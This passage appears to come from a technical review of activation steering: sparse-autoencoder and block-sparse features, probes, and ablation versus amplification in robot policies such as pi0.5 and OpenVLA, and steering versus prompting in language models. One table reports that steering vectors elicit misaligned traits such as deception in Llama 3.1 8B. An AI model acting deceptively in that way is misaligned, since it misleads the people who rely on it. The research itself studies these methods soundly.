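Because the decoder is linear, decoding this average gives the same direction as subtracting the average reconstructions of the two groups. Without filtering, the SAE would add little to a plain difference of averages. The team filters the code by dropping features that are rarely active and features that are often active in both halves of a pair. They can also see which features make up the direction. Feature 4909, for example, was one of the largest contributors to the direction for opening the gripper.

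Khan's team took an SAE that other researchers had trained on text, for layer 25 of the language model Llama 3, and inserted it into a robot model built on the same language model. They therefore needed no robot data to train an SAE, but the one they used was never fitted to robot activations. They tested it on only one simulated task, with one yes-or-no behaviour. Amplifying feature 4909 made the gripper open more often, but it also activated other features.

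*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes a related method that compares whole tasks. The paper trains more than 520 SAEs and scores each feature for concepts such as particular objects and motions. The score is the standardised difference in the feature's activation between tasks with and without the concept, multiplied by how often the feature is among the most active. The method needs only labels for which tasks involve which concept. But tasks with the same object usually also have it in the same place. The paper notes that an object and its location in training vary together in every learned feature, so a high score for "bowl" may reflect the bowl's location.

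### Anchoring features to events

Swann's procedure starts from activations, which a person then interprets. Jin and colleagues start from events in the robot's movements and look for features that change when those events occur. They train SAEs on activations from 50 rollouts per task, then identify the events without using the SAEs.

First, an algorithm marks keyframes, the fewest points on the path of the robot's hand such that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the real path. This yields four to seven keyframes per rollout, typically around moments such as reaching, grasping and releasing. Next, the pipeline groups similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task. Position alone would not distinguish a grasp from a release at the same spot, so the grouping also uses camera images, the gripper's state and the rollout's progress. The pipeline discards any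 group that covers less than half of the task's rollouts.

Finally, it scores every active feature by how well its activation around a keyframe matches a simple shape:

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ)), with δ from −5 to 5

In this formula, t is the time of the keyframe, z is the feature's activation, and q is the shape, which can be a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. The values of q sum to zero, so a feature with constant activation scores zero, however strong it is. The pipeline uses the score of the best-matching shape and averages the scores over rollouts and events.

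No one has to label individual features. A vision-language model adds short descriptions to the events, but these only help people read the results. To see whether timing matters, the team compared the event-based ranking with two others that use a feature's average activation, either near events or over the whole task. In OpenVLA, the event-based ranking shared only 5% of its top features with the others. Removing a single top feature from the event-based ranking lowered simulated success by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 4 or 5 for the others. In π0.5, about half the top features were the same, and the event-based ranking had no clear advantage.

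The results also depend on the SAE's random starting point. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs on the same data and found that the most active features of an episode had similar activation patterns each time. Jin and colleagues used a stricter test, matching features by direction across SAEs with different seeds. For each pair of SAEs, at most two of the top five features matched, although the overall rankings were highly correlated. The underlying patterns seem to be stable, but each SAE may split them up differently, so a feature such as "Feature 128" reflects the particular SAE as well as the model.

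### Features with more than one dimension

All the SAEs so far assume that a feature is a single direction. That suits a variable with one strength, such as "this text is in French", but the position of a robot's hand has three coordinates. The block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which Thomas Fel and colleagues had introduced for vision models, gives each feature a small subspace instead. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to three robot models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The reconstruction is

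x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

Each feature g has a block z_g, which is a row of b numbers, and a matrix D_g, whose b rows are each a direction. The encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest length ‖z_g‖ and sets every number in the other blocks to zero. With b = 1, this is an ordinary TopK SAE, except that its features can also be negative.

A block's length gives the strength of the feature, and the position inside the block gives its value. The helix, a curve shaped like a coil spring, shows why this can help. One number can locate a point along a helix, but the curve needs three dimensions. A single block with b = 3 can hold the whole helix, while an SAE uses many features, each covering a short arc. With the SAE, an engineer would have to discover which features belong together and in what order. Raising just one of them would push the activation along a straight line, which soon leaves the curve.

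The team found robot variables with such shapes. In π0.5, one block tracks the hand's position in space, although the policy receives only joint angles. In MolmoAct2, a block for the gripper forms an X, which reflects how far the gripper is open and which of its two sides the image token shows. The SAE had a separate feature for each side.

#### Weighting errors by their effect on the action

Ordinary training penalises every reconstruction error of the same size equally, even though some errors would change the robot's action and others would not. The Fisher-weighted BSF takes this into account. Let e = x − x̂ be the error and g the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's action tokens with respect to the activation. A small error then changes that log-probability by about e · g. Averaging the square over many examples gives

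average of (e · g)² = e F eᵀ

where F, the Fisher matrix, is the average of gᵀg, with e and g written as rows. If the gradient is always 3 along one axis and 0.1 along another, an error on the first axis costs 900 times as much as an equal error on the second. The training loss keeps one fifth of its weight on ordinary squared error, because otherwise the featurizer could ignore every direction that does not affect the action. Collecting the gradients takes extra work. The team computed about 28 million of them per layer, from 2,000 DROID episodes, and only for MolmoAct2.

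#### Are BSFs better than SAEs?

The team trained SAEs on the same data for comparison. The main BSFs used 21 active blocks with three coordinates each, and the SAEs used 63 active features, so both had 63 active numbers. In a separate test at layer 13 of MolmoAct2, larger blocks improved reconstruction when the number of active blocks stayed the same, as expected, because each block then carries more numbers. Blocks with 16 coordinates had an effective dimension of only about 5.3 on average, so very large blocks seem unnecessary. Fisher weighting reconstructed activations less accurately but better preserved the probabilities of the recorded actions.

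To compare individual features, the team tried to predict each of ten variables, including the hand's position, the state of the gripper and the progress of the episode, from the single best feature for it. BSF features did better than SAE features, especially in the middle and later layers. Removing a BSF feature also moved the predicted position of the hand further than removing an SAE feature. The design of both comparisons favours BSFs, because a block gives the probe three numbers instead of one, and removing it takes away three coordinates. A comparison with groups of three related SAE features would be fairer, although BSFs are meant to avoid the work of finding such groups.

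Training a BSF doesn't show which blocks can steer the model. To find them, the team again uses contrast, running the model with two instructions or scenes that lead it to different objects and ranking the blocks by how much they differ. They then add blocks to the edit until it has at least 75% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, and remove any that aren't needed. The same search works for SAEs. In tests on fixed inputs, BSFs usually needed fewer features, but SAE edits to image tokens carried over better to inputs outside the search.

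A few labels can also identify a block. To find a block for recovering from a failed grasp, the team labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps. A single π0.5 block was active in 56 of the recoveries and in none of the successful grasps.

### Pooled or per-token data

An SAE can learn from each token's activation or from the average activation at each timestep. Swann and colleagues mostly used averages to save storage. π0.5 processes 768 image tokens at each timestep, plus text, and storing all their activations for 2,000 DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes per layer. They also argue that a timestep is the natural unit for a robot, since it corresponds to one observation and one decision.

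Pooling dilutes each word of the instruction to roughly 1/800 of the average. This may be why the general features the team highlights mostly describe phases of movement, not the objects named in the instruction. When the team tried SAEs on individual text tokens and one pooled vector per camera, they found a feature for nouns, but most features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of being general. They suspected they needed more data.

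Grant, Zhao and Wang tested pooling more directly in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They trained SAEs on the average of the 50 action tokens in π0.5's action expert, then replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions during rollouts. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAEs explained over 95% of the variance. The averages had lost the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. SmolVLA did equally well either way. The result doesn't rule out steering with pooled features, because Swann and colleagues add a direction to the original activations and leave the rest unchanged.

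Per-token training does not guarantee usable reconstructions either. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' SAE for layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance, but no rollouts succeeded with its reconstructions. They attribute this to OpenVLA's action bins, where a small error can select the wrong bin and compound from step to step. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured what the policy needs, so the rollout test is worth running.

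The studies also differ greatly in how much data they used. The figure for Grant's team is the one given in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*.

| Study | Unit | Activations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues, LIBERO | pooled timestep | 273,465 | 1,693 |
| Swann and colleagues, DROID | pooled timestep | 567,088 | 2,000 |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | action token | about 500,000 | – |
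| Jin and colleagues | token | – | 500 per SAE |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* | token | about 52 million | 45,344 |

By number of episodes, the BSF corpus is about 23 times larger than Swann's DROID set. The BSF team describes it as about a hundred times larger than the next largest, but this compares tokens with whole timesteps. The corpus has roughly 1,150 tokens per episode, less than two timesteps' worth in π0.5, so the number of episodes is a better measure. The team's SAEs also benefited from the extra data and came close to the BSFs in several steering tests. Some of the progress since the early robot SAEs is therefore probably due to more varied, unpooled data rather than the new architecture.

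### What each method can discover

Value vectors can only reveal features that the vocabulary can express. This makes them less useful for behaviour that can't be prompted, because a variable without a word, such as one particular way of tilting a cup, may not show up in any list of tokens. The method can still help when a word exists but prompting with it has little effect. For example, "slow" may be linked to slow movement inside the model even if adding it to the prompt changes nothing.

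A probe can be trained on measurements of a variable even if no word describes it. Probes are therefore the most direct choice for lift height, grasp point and other variables that engineers know they want to control. They can't reveal a variable that nobody thought of, and averaging over tokens can hide details that depend on one part of the image.

Contrasting inputs requires even less, since a few well-matched pairs may be enough. But the resulting direction includes everything that differs between the two sides, so its quality depends on how well the researcher matched them. Filtering the features removes some of the irrelevant differences but cannot separate two things that always change together.

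Of the methods here, only SAEs and BSFs can find a variable nobody was looking for. They find features that recur in the recorded activations and help reconstruct them, so they may miss rare events and faint signals. Jin and colleagues measured some of this loss in OpenVLA by predicting whether a rollout had succeeded. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, their balanced accuracy was 89% to 98% using the rollout's average activations and 79% to 93% using the SAE's codes. BSFs aren't restricted to single directions, but researchers still have to choose the block size in advance and interpret the blocks, as they would any other feature.

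Anchoring features to events removes much of the need for that interpretation, but only for events that are visible in the path of the hand. The algorithm marks no keyframe if an object slips in the gripper or the grip force changes while the arm keeps moving smoothly. Jin and colleagues suggest adding signals for contact, force and the motion of objects, which would extend the method to some of the behaviours that are hardest to describe in an instruction.

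## What is the difference between amplifying and ablating a feature?

Amplifying a feature increases its presence in an activation, and ablating it removes its contribution. Amplifying tests whether more of the feature is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating tests whether the model needs the feature for something it already does. An engineer who wants a movement that no instruction produces will usually have to amplify something, because the relevant feature may never be active. Ablation is the more natural tool for stopping a behaviour that persists despite instructions.

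### Four edits and a worked example

In these formulas, x is the activation, d is the feature's unit-length direction, and z is the strength that the SAE's encoder computes for the feature on this input.

- Adding: x′ = x + αd
- Clamping to a value c: x′ = x + (c − z)d
- SAE ablation: x′ = x − zd
- Projection: x′ = x − (x · d)d

Adding changes the activation by the same amount on every input. Clamping replaces the SAE's current reading of the feature with c, so the change is larger when the feature is weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used clamping. SAE ablation is clamping with c = 0. Projection removes the activation's entire component along d, regardless of the SAE's reading.

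Suppose the activation is x = (3, 1), the feature's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE's value for the feature is z = 2. The component of the activation along the direction is x · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| Edit | Change | Edited activation | Change if z were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, α = 3 | +3d | (4.8, 3.4) | +3d |
| Clamping, c = 5 | +3d | (4.8, 3.4) | +5d |
| SAE ablation | −2d | (1.8, −0.6) | none |
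| Projection | −2.6d | (1.44, −1.08) | −(x · d)d |

Adding 3d and clamping to 5 give the same result here only because the reading is 2. If the reading were 4, clamping to 5 would add only 1d, while the other method would still add 3d.

Robotics papers often use a variant that multiplies the reading by a factor s, which changes the activation by (s − 1)zd. A factor of 0 is SAE ablation, and a factor of 1.5 adds one d in the example. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* notes that no factor has any effect when the feature is silent, because z is 0. A paper that reports "amplifying" a feature this way has therefore not tested whether turning on a silent feature can start a behaviour. Negative factors change the activation more than ablation does. A factor of −3 turns the reading of 2 into −6, a change of −8d, compared with −2d for ablation.

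All the SAE edits above leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction can hurt performance even when no feature is edited. Jin and colleagues found that doing this in OpenVLA's last layer lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%, so they add only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation.

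### Why SAE ablation and projection differ

In the example, SAE ablation leaves 0.6 units along d, and projection leaves none. The results differ because the encoder's reading is not simply x · d. The encoder usually has its own weights and a bias, and it can learn to discount the part of x · d that comes from other features with overlapping directions. The SAEs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* use the same weights for encoding and decoding, but their readings still differ from x · d because the encoder first subtracts an offset and then keeps only the 64 largest values.

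We can't tell from the activation alone whether the remaining 0.6 belongs to the feature. Suppose a second feature has strength 1.9 and points along (0.95, −0.32), which has a cosine of about 0.32 with d. This second feature accounts for the whole remainder, (1.8, −0.6). SAE ablation leaves it intact, while projection lowers its reading from 1.9 to 1.7. But if there is no second feature and the SAE has underestimated the first feature's strength, SAE ablation has left almost a quarter of the first feature in place.

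Projection is therefore more thorough than SAE ablation but less selective. It also acts on inputs where the feature's SAE activation is zero, and can disrupt the model's processing of them.

### Sufficient and necessary features

Suppose either of two features is enough to make a robot slow down near a glass. Amplifying one slows the robot, but ablating one changes nothing because the other still works. Now suppose the robot slows down only when both features are active. Ablating either one stops the behaviour, but amplifying one does nothing while the other is inactive. A feature can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so a failed test does not show that the feature is irrelevant.

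Amplifying has no natural upper limit. In the example, adding 3d already increases the activation's length from 3.2 to 5.9. If amplifying pushes the activation outside its normal range, the model may behave in ways that have little to do with the feature's usual role.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, that is most active when the model writes that it is an AI without personal thoughts or emotions. Without any edit, 87.5% of its answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained such a disclaimer. Adding 500 units of the feature's direction, about a third of the average length of an activation, lowered the share to 34.4%, and adding 1,000 units lowered it to zero. At 500 units, the model wrote about its deep contemplation and introspection instead. Only 12 of the 96 answers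 at this strength were free of heavy repetition, although a standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96.

A feature in another small model, Gemma-2-2B, produced a cleaner change. Subtracting 200 units of its direction lowered the share of disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and put every answer in the first person plural ("we"). About 89% of these answers had no heavy repetition. In both models, the feature's label described its effect at ordinary strengths but did not predict the effect of strong steering.

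Ablating a feature can take the model outside its normal range, just as amplifying one can, even though ablation removes only what the SAE detects. This can happen with a feature that is active at nearly every step, because later layers have hardly ever processed an activation without it. If the model fails when such a feature is set to zero, the failure is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

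### The same feature in both directions

Jin and colleagues showed that either test can be misleading on its own. They scaled feature 21 in π0.5's action expert while the simulated robot put a bowl on a stove, and measured how high it lifted the bowl. They tested each scaling factor from the same 30 starting states.

| Factor | Change in maximum lift | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
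| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The policy can't do the task without feature 21, but the feature is a weak control for the height of the lift. Halving it made no reliable difference, and doubling it raised the bowl by less than a centimetre, so the ablation alone doesn't show that the feature sets the height.

The team then replaced the instruction with an unrelated one that involved no manipulation. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. With feature 21 amplified, the lift was on average 4.1 cm lower than without the edit. Jin and colleagues therefore do not claim that the feature can produce the movement without an instruction. But because they scaled the feature, the edit had no effect whenever the feature was inactive. Adding the feature's direction outright would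 better test whether it is sufficient.

Few robot studies test both amplifying and ablating the same features. In their March 2026 preprint, Swann and colleagues steer by adding decoder directions. According to Buurmeijer and colleagues, Swann and colleagues' later paper for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning uses both additive and ablative steering to validate features.

### Features that matter only together

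If several features can do the same job, ablating them one at a time will not reveal the role of any of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for such a group in Qwen3-1.7B. They chose three features that each seemed to steer the model towards philosophical themes: one for philosophy of mind, one for the AI disclaimers, and one for wonder at the cosmos. The features' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.24.

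They tested the features on three questions about the model's interests and three practical requests: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting 500 units of any one direction left the practical answers intact. When they subtracted 500 units of all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but contained meaningless codes instead of content. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers. The engine explanation also repeated itself in a loop.

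The combined push is almost twice as long as each single one, so size might explain the damage. The study includes three checks on this:

- Random directions, at a strength that distorted the activations about as much, produced the pattern in 6 of 2,400 answers.
- The philosophy-of-mind feature alone, at double strength, produced it in 1 of 90.
- Five other sets of three features, matched for size and active on the practical requests, produced it in none of 360.

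The other sets caused a different kind of damage, with between 8% and 54% of answers degenerating into loops or fragments, compared with 4% for the original three.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for meaningful content. The controls provide good evidence that this combination has an effect of its own, but the evidence for necessity is weaker. The edit subtracts a fixed amount at every token, whatever the feature's current strength. If a feature's strength is 50, subtracting 500 leaves it at −450, which pushes in the opposite direction instead of removing the feature. The numbers are also small, and the 95% interval for the single feature at double strength (0.2% to 6.0%) overlaps slightly with the interval for the three together (4.8% to 18.7%).

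The results on Gemma make the interpretation even harder. Adding 200 units of three features broke 58.3% of the practical answers, while adding one of them at the same strength broke none. Random directions of matched size broke 1.7%. A missing feature can't explain these failures, because nothing was removed. A more direct test of necessity would subtract each feature's actual contribution, zd, first separately and then together.

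### Ablation in robot models

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* contains the largest set of ablations in robot models, covering 15,096 combinations of a concept and a task in five VLAs. Ablating one feature associated with the concept had no effect on task success in 28% of cases in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T N1.5, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert and of the part of GR00T that generates actions, at least 40% of ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

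The paper attributes the null results to redundancy, with each concept spread over several features. That is plausible, but there are other possible causes. The feature may have been barely active during the task, or removing it may have changed the robot's path without making the task fail. Jin and colleagues observed such changes in OpenVLA, even when the robot succeeded both with and without the edit. Ablating a feature tied to events in the movement shifted the hand's path by 4.5 cm on average in these cases, compared with 1.8 cm for a random active feature.

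A feature can also identify a task well without being needed for it. On long tasks, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found single features in π0.5 that perfectly separated, for example, tasks that involved opening something from those that did not. In a separate test on object tasks, ablating features chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%, while ablating those chosen for their correlation with the arm's movements lowered it by 14 points.

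Jin and colleagues ablated features one at a time in two models. The table gives success rates averaged over features and LIBERO task groups. The ranges cover different layers and, for the top features, also three ranking methods.

| Part of the model | No edit | Top-ranked feature ablated | Random active feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49–64% | 69% |
| π0.5, backbone | 97% | 94–97% | 96% |
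| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

#### Is the backbone redundant?

Ablating any one feature hardly affects the π0.5 backbone, as we would expect if its features are redundant. Jin and colleagues then ablated 16 random active features at once. At the first layer, this reduced success on LIBERO's goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%, and on the other task groups by 16 to 46 points. At layer 16, it made almost no difference.

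This fits the idea that features compensate for one another, but removing 16 features is also a much larger disturbance than removing one. The experiment has no control like the size-matched random directions in the Qwen study, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from losing these particular features.

#### Why does the action expert collapse?

In the action expert, nearly every top-ranked feature looks indispensable. This may be partly because two of the three rankings favour features with high average activation, so ablating them makes a large change. To test how much the size of the change matters, Jin and colleagues lowered a top feature to 60% of its value, then pushed the activation equally far along other directions instead. Success fell from 99% to 77% with the SAE feature, to 79.5% with a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot), and to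 89% with a random direction. The random push lowered success by nearly half as much as the feature edit. In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had a clear effect.

The team also tested whether suppressing a feature hurts the task it was selected on more than other tasks. For each of 30 events from LIBERO's long tasks, they suppressed the highest-scoring feature on the event's own task and on an unrelated one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In the action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. These features probably support general skills such as reaching and grasping, which both tasks require.

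Ablation by projection is similarly imprecise. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained probes that predicted the robot's actions from its activations with an R² of 97–98%. Projecting out the probes' directions necessarily lowered the R² to about zero, and the rollouts failed. The policy evidently relies on something in those directions, but a robot can fail a task for many reasons, so a lower success rate is weak evidence about any specific behaviour. To show that a feature drives an unwanted behaviour, an ablation should remove that behaviour and leave the rest of the task working.

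### The smallest edit that reaches a target

All four edits require someone to choose a strength or accept complete removal. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller calculates the strength instead. It takes the reading of a linear probe, ξ̂ = W · x + b, and a target interval from ξmin to ξmax, such as an acceptable range for the hand's height. The aim is to find the shortest vector u that brings the reading of x + u into this interval.

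Adding u changes the reading by W · u. Any u can be split into a part along W and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes u longer but leaves the reading unchanged, so the shortest solution has none. That leaves u = sW for some number s, which changes the reading by s‖W‖². The smallest change that works brings the reading exactly to the nearer edge of the interval. Solving for s gives

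- u = (ξmax − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖² if the reading is too high;
- u = (ξmin − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖² if it is too low;
- u = 0 if it is already inside.

In the worked example, let W = d and b = 0, with an upper limit of 1. The reading is 2.6, so u = (1 − 2.6)d = −1.6d. The edited activation is (2.04, −0.28), and its reading is 2.04 × 0.6 − 0.28 × 0.8 = 1, which is the limit. If both limits were 0, the controller would subtract 2.6d, which is the same as projection. If both limits were c, the controller would perform a form of clamping that uses the probe's reading instead of the SAE's.

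A fixed push can't cap high readings at 1 without also lowering readings that are already below 1. Suppose three inputs have readings of 2.6, 1.5 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.5d from each lowers the average to 1, but the highest reading is still 2.1. The controller subtracts 1.6d from the first and 0.5d from the second, which brings both to 1, and leaves the third unchanged.

The probe takes the average over all tokens as input, so many different changes to the tokens could produce the required shift. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that adding the same u to every token gives the smallest sum of squared changes. With two tokens, shifting both by −1.6d gives a sum of 2 × 1.6² = 5.12, while shifting only one by −3.2d moves the average equally far but gives 10.24. With 800 tokens, putting the whole change on one token would make the sum 800 times as large as spreading it evenly.

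"Smallest" here refers only to length. A short edit in a direction the policy is very sensitive to can do more harm than a long edit in another direction. Fisher weighting addresses the same problem in BSFs.

#### What the guarantee covers

The controller is derived so that it always brings the probe's reading into the interval the user chose. It would do this even with a useless probe, such as one trained on randomly shuffled labels, and there would then be no reason to expect the robot to behave differently.

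The VLA never uses the probe. It may compute its movement from other directions that also carry information about height, or from differences between tokens, which don't change when every token receives the same push. In π0.5, the action expert also attends to the backbone's earlier layers, which come before the edit. Later layers and the next camera image can also counteract the change. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore test behaviour separately. When they steered a physical robot to take a mug by its handle, it still grasped the rim in about a quarter of the rollouts.

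### Choosing the layer and the tokens

An edit at an early layer can affect more of the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues pushed π0 and π0-FAST along probe directions at different layers and found that the same push generally changed the predicted movement less in later layers. They suggest that this is partly because activation vectors are longer in those layers. Jin and colleagues note that π0.5 discards the output of its last backbone layer, so editing that output can't affect the movement.

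The information also has to be in a usable form at the chosen layer. In the filler-word experiment from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, an edit at backbone layers 2 and 5 restored π0.5's goal, but an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed. The team infers that the model reads the instruction early.

Which tokens to edit depends on the architecture, so an edit that fails on one set of tokens may still work on another. In π0.5, one direction worked when the team added it to every instruction token. In SmolVLA, the same approach failed in all 150 rollouts, but giving each token position its own vector restored the goal in 26 of 50. X-VLA's encoder spreads the instruction into the image tokens, so the edit had to cover those as well. No version the team tried worked in OpenVLA-OFT.

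### Choosing the timing and strength

The effects of a continuous edit can compound over a rollout. Jin and colleagues ablated one top feature in π0.5's action expert for different durations on 12 tasks, starting only from states where the unmodified policy succeeded. The average success rate was 16.7% when they ablated the feature for the whole rollout, 71.1% when they ablated it only for the last 30 steps before the expected completion, and 83.9% when they ablated it only for the last 10. Ablating it for an earlier stretch of 30 steps reduced the success rate to 58.3%, but they had chosen that stretch because the feature was especially active then, so the comparison does not isolate timing. On two of the tasks, ablating the feature for the whole rollout made no difference.

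GR00T seems to depend more on the start of a rollout. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ablating features only in the early part lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as ablating them throughout (30.5 points). Ablating them only in the middle or only at the end lowered it by about 14 points. π0.5 was most sensitive while carrying an object. An engineer who knows when a behaviour occurs can therefore limit the edit to that phase and probably avoid some damage. The interval controller does something similar automatically, since it adds nothing while the reading is acceptable.

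Steering strength is difficult to set because success can drop abruptly. When Jin and colleagues gradually reduced features in π0.5's action expert, success stayed high and then collapsed over a narrow range of factors. The size of the drop also varies between models. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a factor of −3 lowered success by 84 points in π0.5's action expert but by only 6 in OpenVLA-OFT. GR00T lost 68 points at a factor of 9, while SmolVLA lost 3 at a factor of 5.

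A weak edit can still harm performance. The same paper mixed activations from another task into π0.5's action expert in different proportions. When half of the activation came from the other task, 34 of 35 rollouts followed that task. When a quarter did, only 4 rollouts followed it, but success on the instructed task still fell from 97% to 54%.

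## In language models, does steering reach anything a good prompt does not?

When people can describe a behaviour in words, a good prompt usually controls a language model at least as well as steering does, and damages its answers less. Steering's advantages are that it can make a model follow a prompt more reliably and that engineers can adjust its strength continuously. It is much less clear whether steering can also produce behaviour that no prompt can, because most comparisons try only one or two prompts per behaviour.

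### The case against steering

AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, tests how well a method can work a given concept, such as baseball, into a model's answers. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept (c), whether it responds to the user's request (r), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

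An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any grade is zero, the answer scores zero, so a method can't score well by mentioning baseball in incoherent text.

Prompting clearly won in the original results, which *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists for 500 concepts in each of two Google models. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.08, adding a difference of averages scored 0.32, and steering with SAE features scored 0.19. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.73, 0.18 and 0.15. An answer with no zero on any of the three points scores at least 1, so at most 19% of the larger model's SAE-steered answers can have been even minimally acceptable on all three.

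The prompts in AxBench were reasonably strong, since a language model wrote one for each concept. But every concept came with a written description, so the benchmark contains only targets that someone can put into words. Although AxBench is a good test of whether steering can replace prompting, it is therefore a poor test of whether steering can reach targets that prompts cannot.

### Choosing better features

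Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are. AxBench relied on feature labels written by language models and used the same steering strength for every feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen changed both.

To label the features, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, then checked how well this share predicted each tag. They ignored rare tags, dropped features that scored poorly on a separate measure of steering ability, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tried 20 strengths for each feature, using cross-validation so that no strength was scored on the answers used to choose it.

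On several forums, the selected features about matched AxBench's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. They still did worse than prompting, which is not among the "simple baselines" that the paper's full title says SAEs can outperform. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the grade for including the concept, so the remaining shortfall must come mainly from less relevant or less fluent answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

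Their result also depends on being able to choose the target. They searched for topics that had a good feature, whereas an engineer usually starts with a behaviour and may not find a suitable feature for it. When they tested 100 random features with the original labels, the scores were close to AxBench's. So some of the SAEs' features steer well, but a randomly chosen one is unlikely to.

### Traits and public figures

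Steering can target behaviours as well as topics. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 15. Another model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

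| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak attribute the split to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. They describe a trait such as extraversion as a general tendency that the model already represents, so adding a vector can strengthen it. Imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life and work, and they doubt that steering can inject knowledge that isn't already active in the context.

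The model evidently has this knowledge, because a one-line prompt brings it out. Adding a constant vector may be the wrong way to retrieve it. An answer about Curie's childhood and one about radium need different facts at different words, but this method adds the same vector throughout. Extraversion, by contrast, can affect every sentence in much the same way. Testing an edit that varies from token to token would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should improve results for public figures if the constant vector is the problem.

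Steering's lead on personality traits is also weak evidence that it goes beyond prompting. The lead is 2.9 points on five traits, and the prompt was only "You are", followed by a description and the question. A more careful prompt could plausibly close the gap. Steering also scored worse on relevance, averaging 44.0 against about 80 for prompting, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages seem to include steering strengths well beyond the best one, so they probably overstate the damage at a sensible setting.

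Bas and Novak also could not predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The distance between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.045), so an engineer has to try each vector.

### Fine control

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested more exact goals than putting a topic or a trait into an answer, along with longer tasks in which a model uses tools. In the tests of exact control, the prompted model received an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", while the steered model received only the user's question. Its steering vector came from comparing activations on other questions with and without the instruction.

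The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the best of five steering methods, chosen separately for each row, which favours steering.

| Measure | No steering | Prompt | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints followed | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Correct tool call after a follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Multi-turn tool tasks completed | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| MATH500 problems solved | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
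| Reduction in reasoning length | – | 41.5% | 3.2% |
| Safe and unsafe actions told apart | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

With prompting, the two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, also followed about 90% of the exact constraints, compared with 28% and 34% with the best steering methods. Steering worked best for lowercase text, which requires the same thing at every word. It never made a model end its answer with "Hope this helps!", which prompting did reliably. Steering probably fails here because it applies the same push at every word, whether or not the answer is about to end.

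On multi-turn tool tasks, steering did slightly better than prompting in all three models. Over 600 conversations, it had 6 more successes in Qwen, 14 more in Llama and 1 more in Gemma. Chance could easily explain these differences, since the comparison is between the best of several steering methods and a single prompt.

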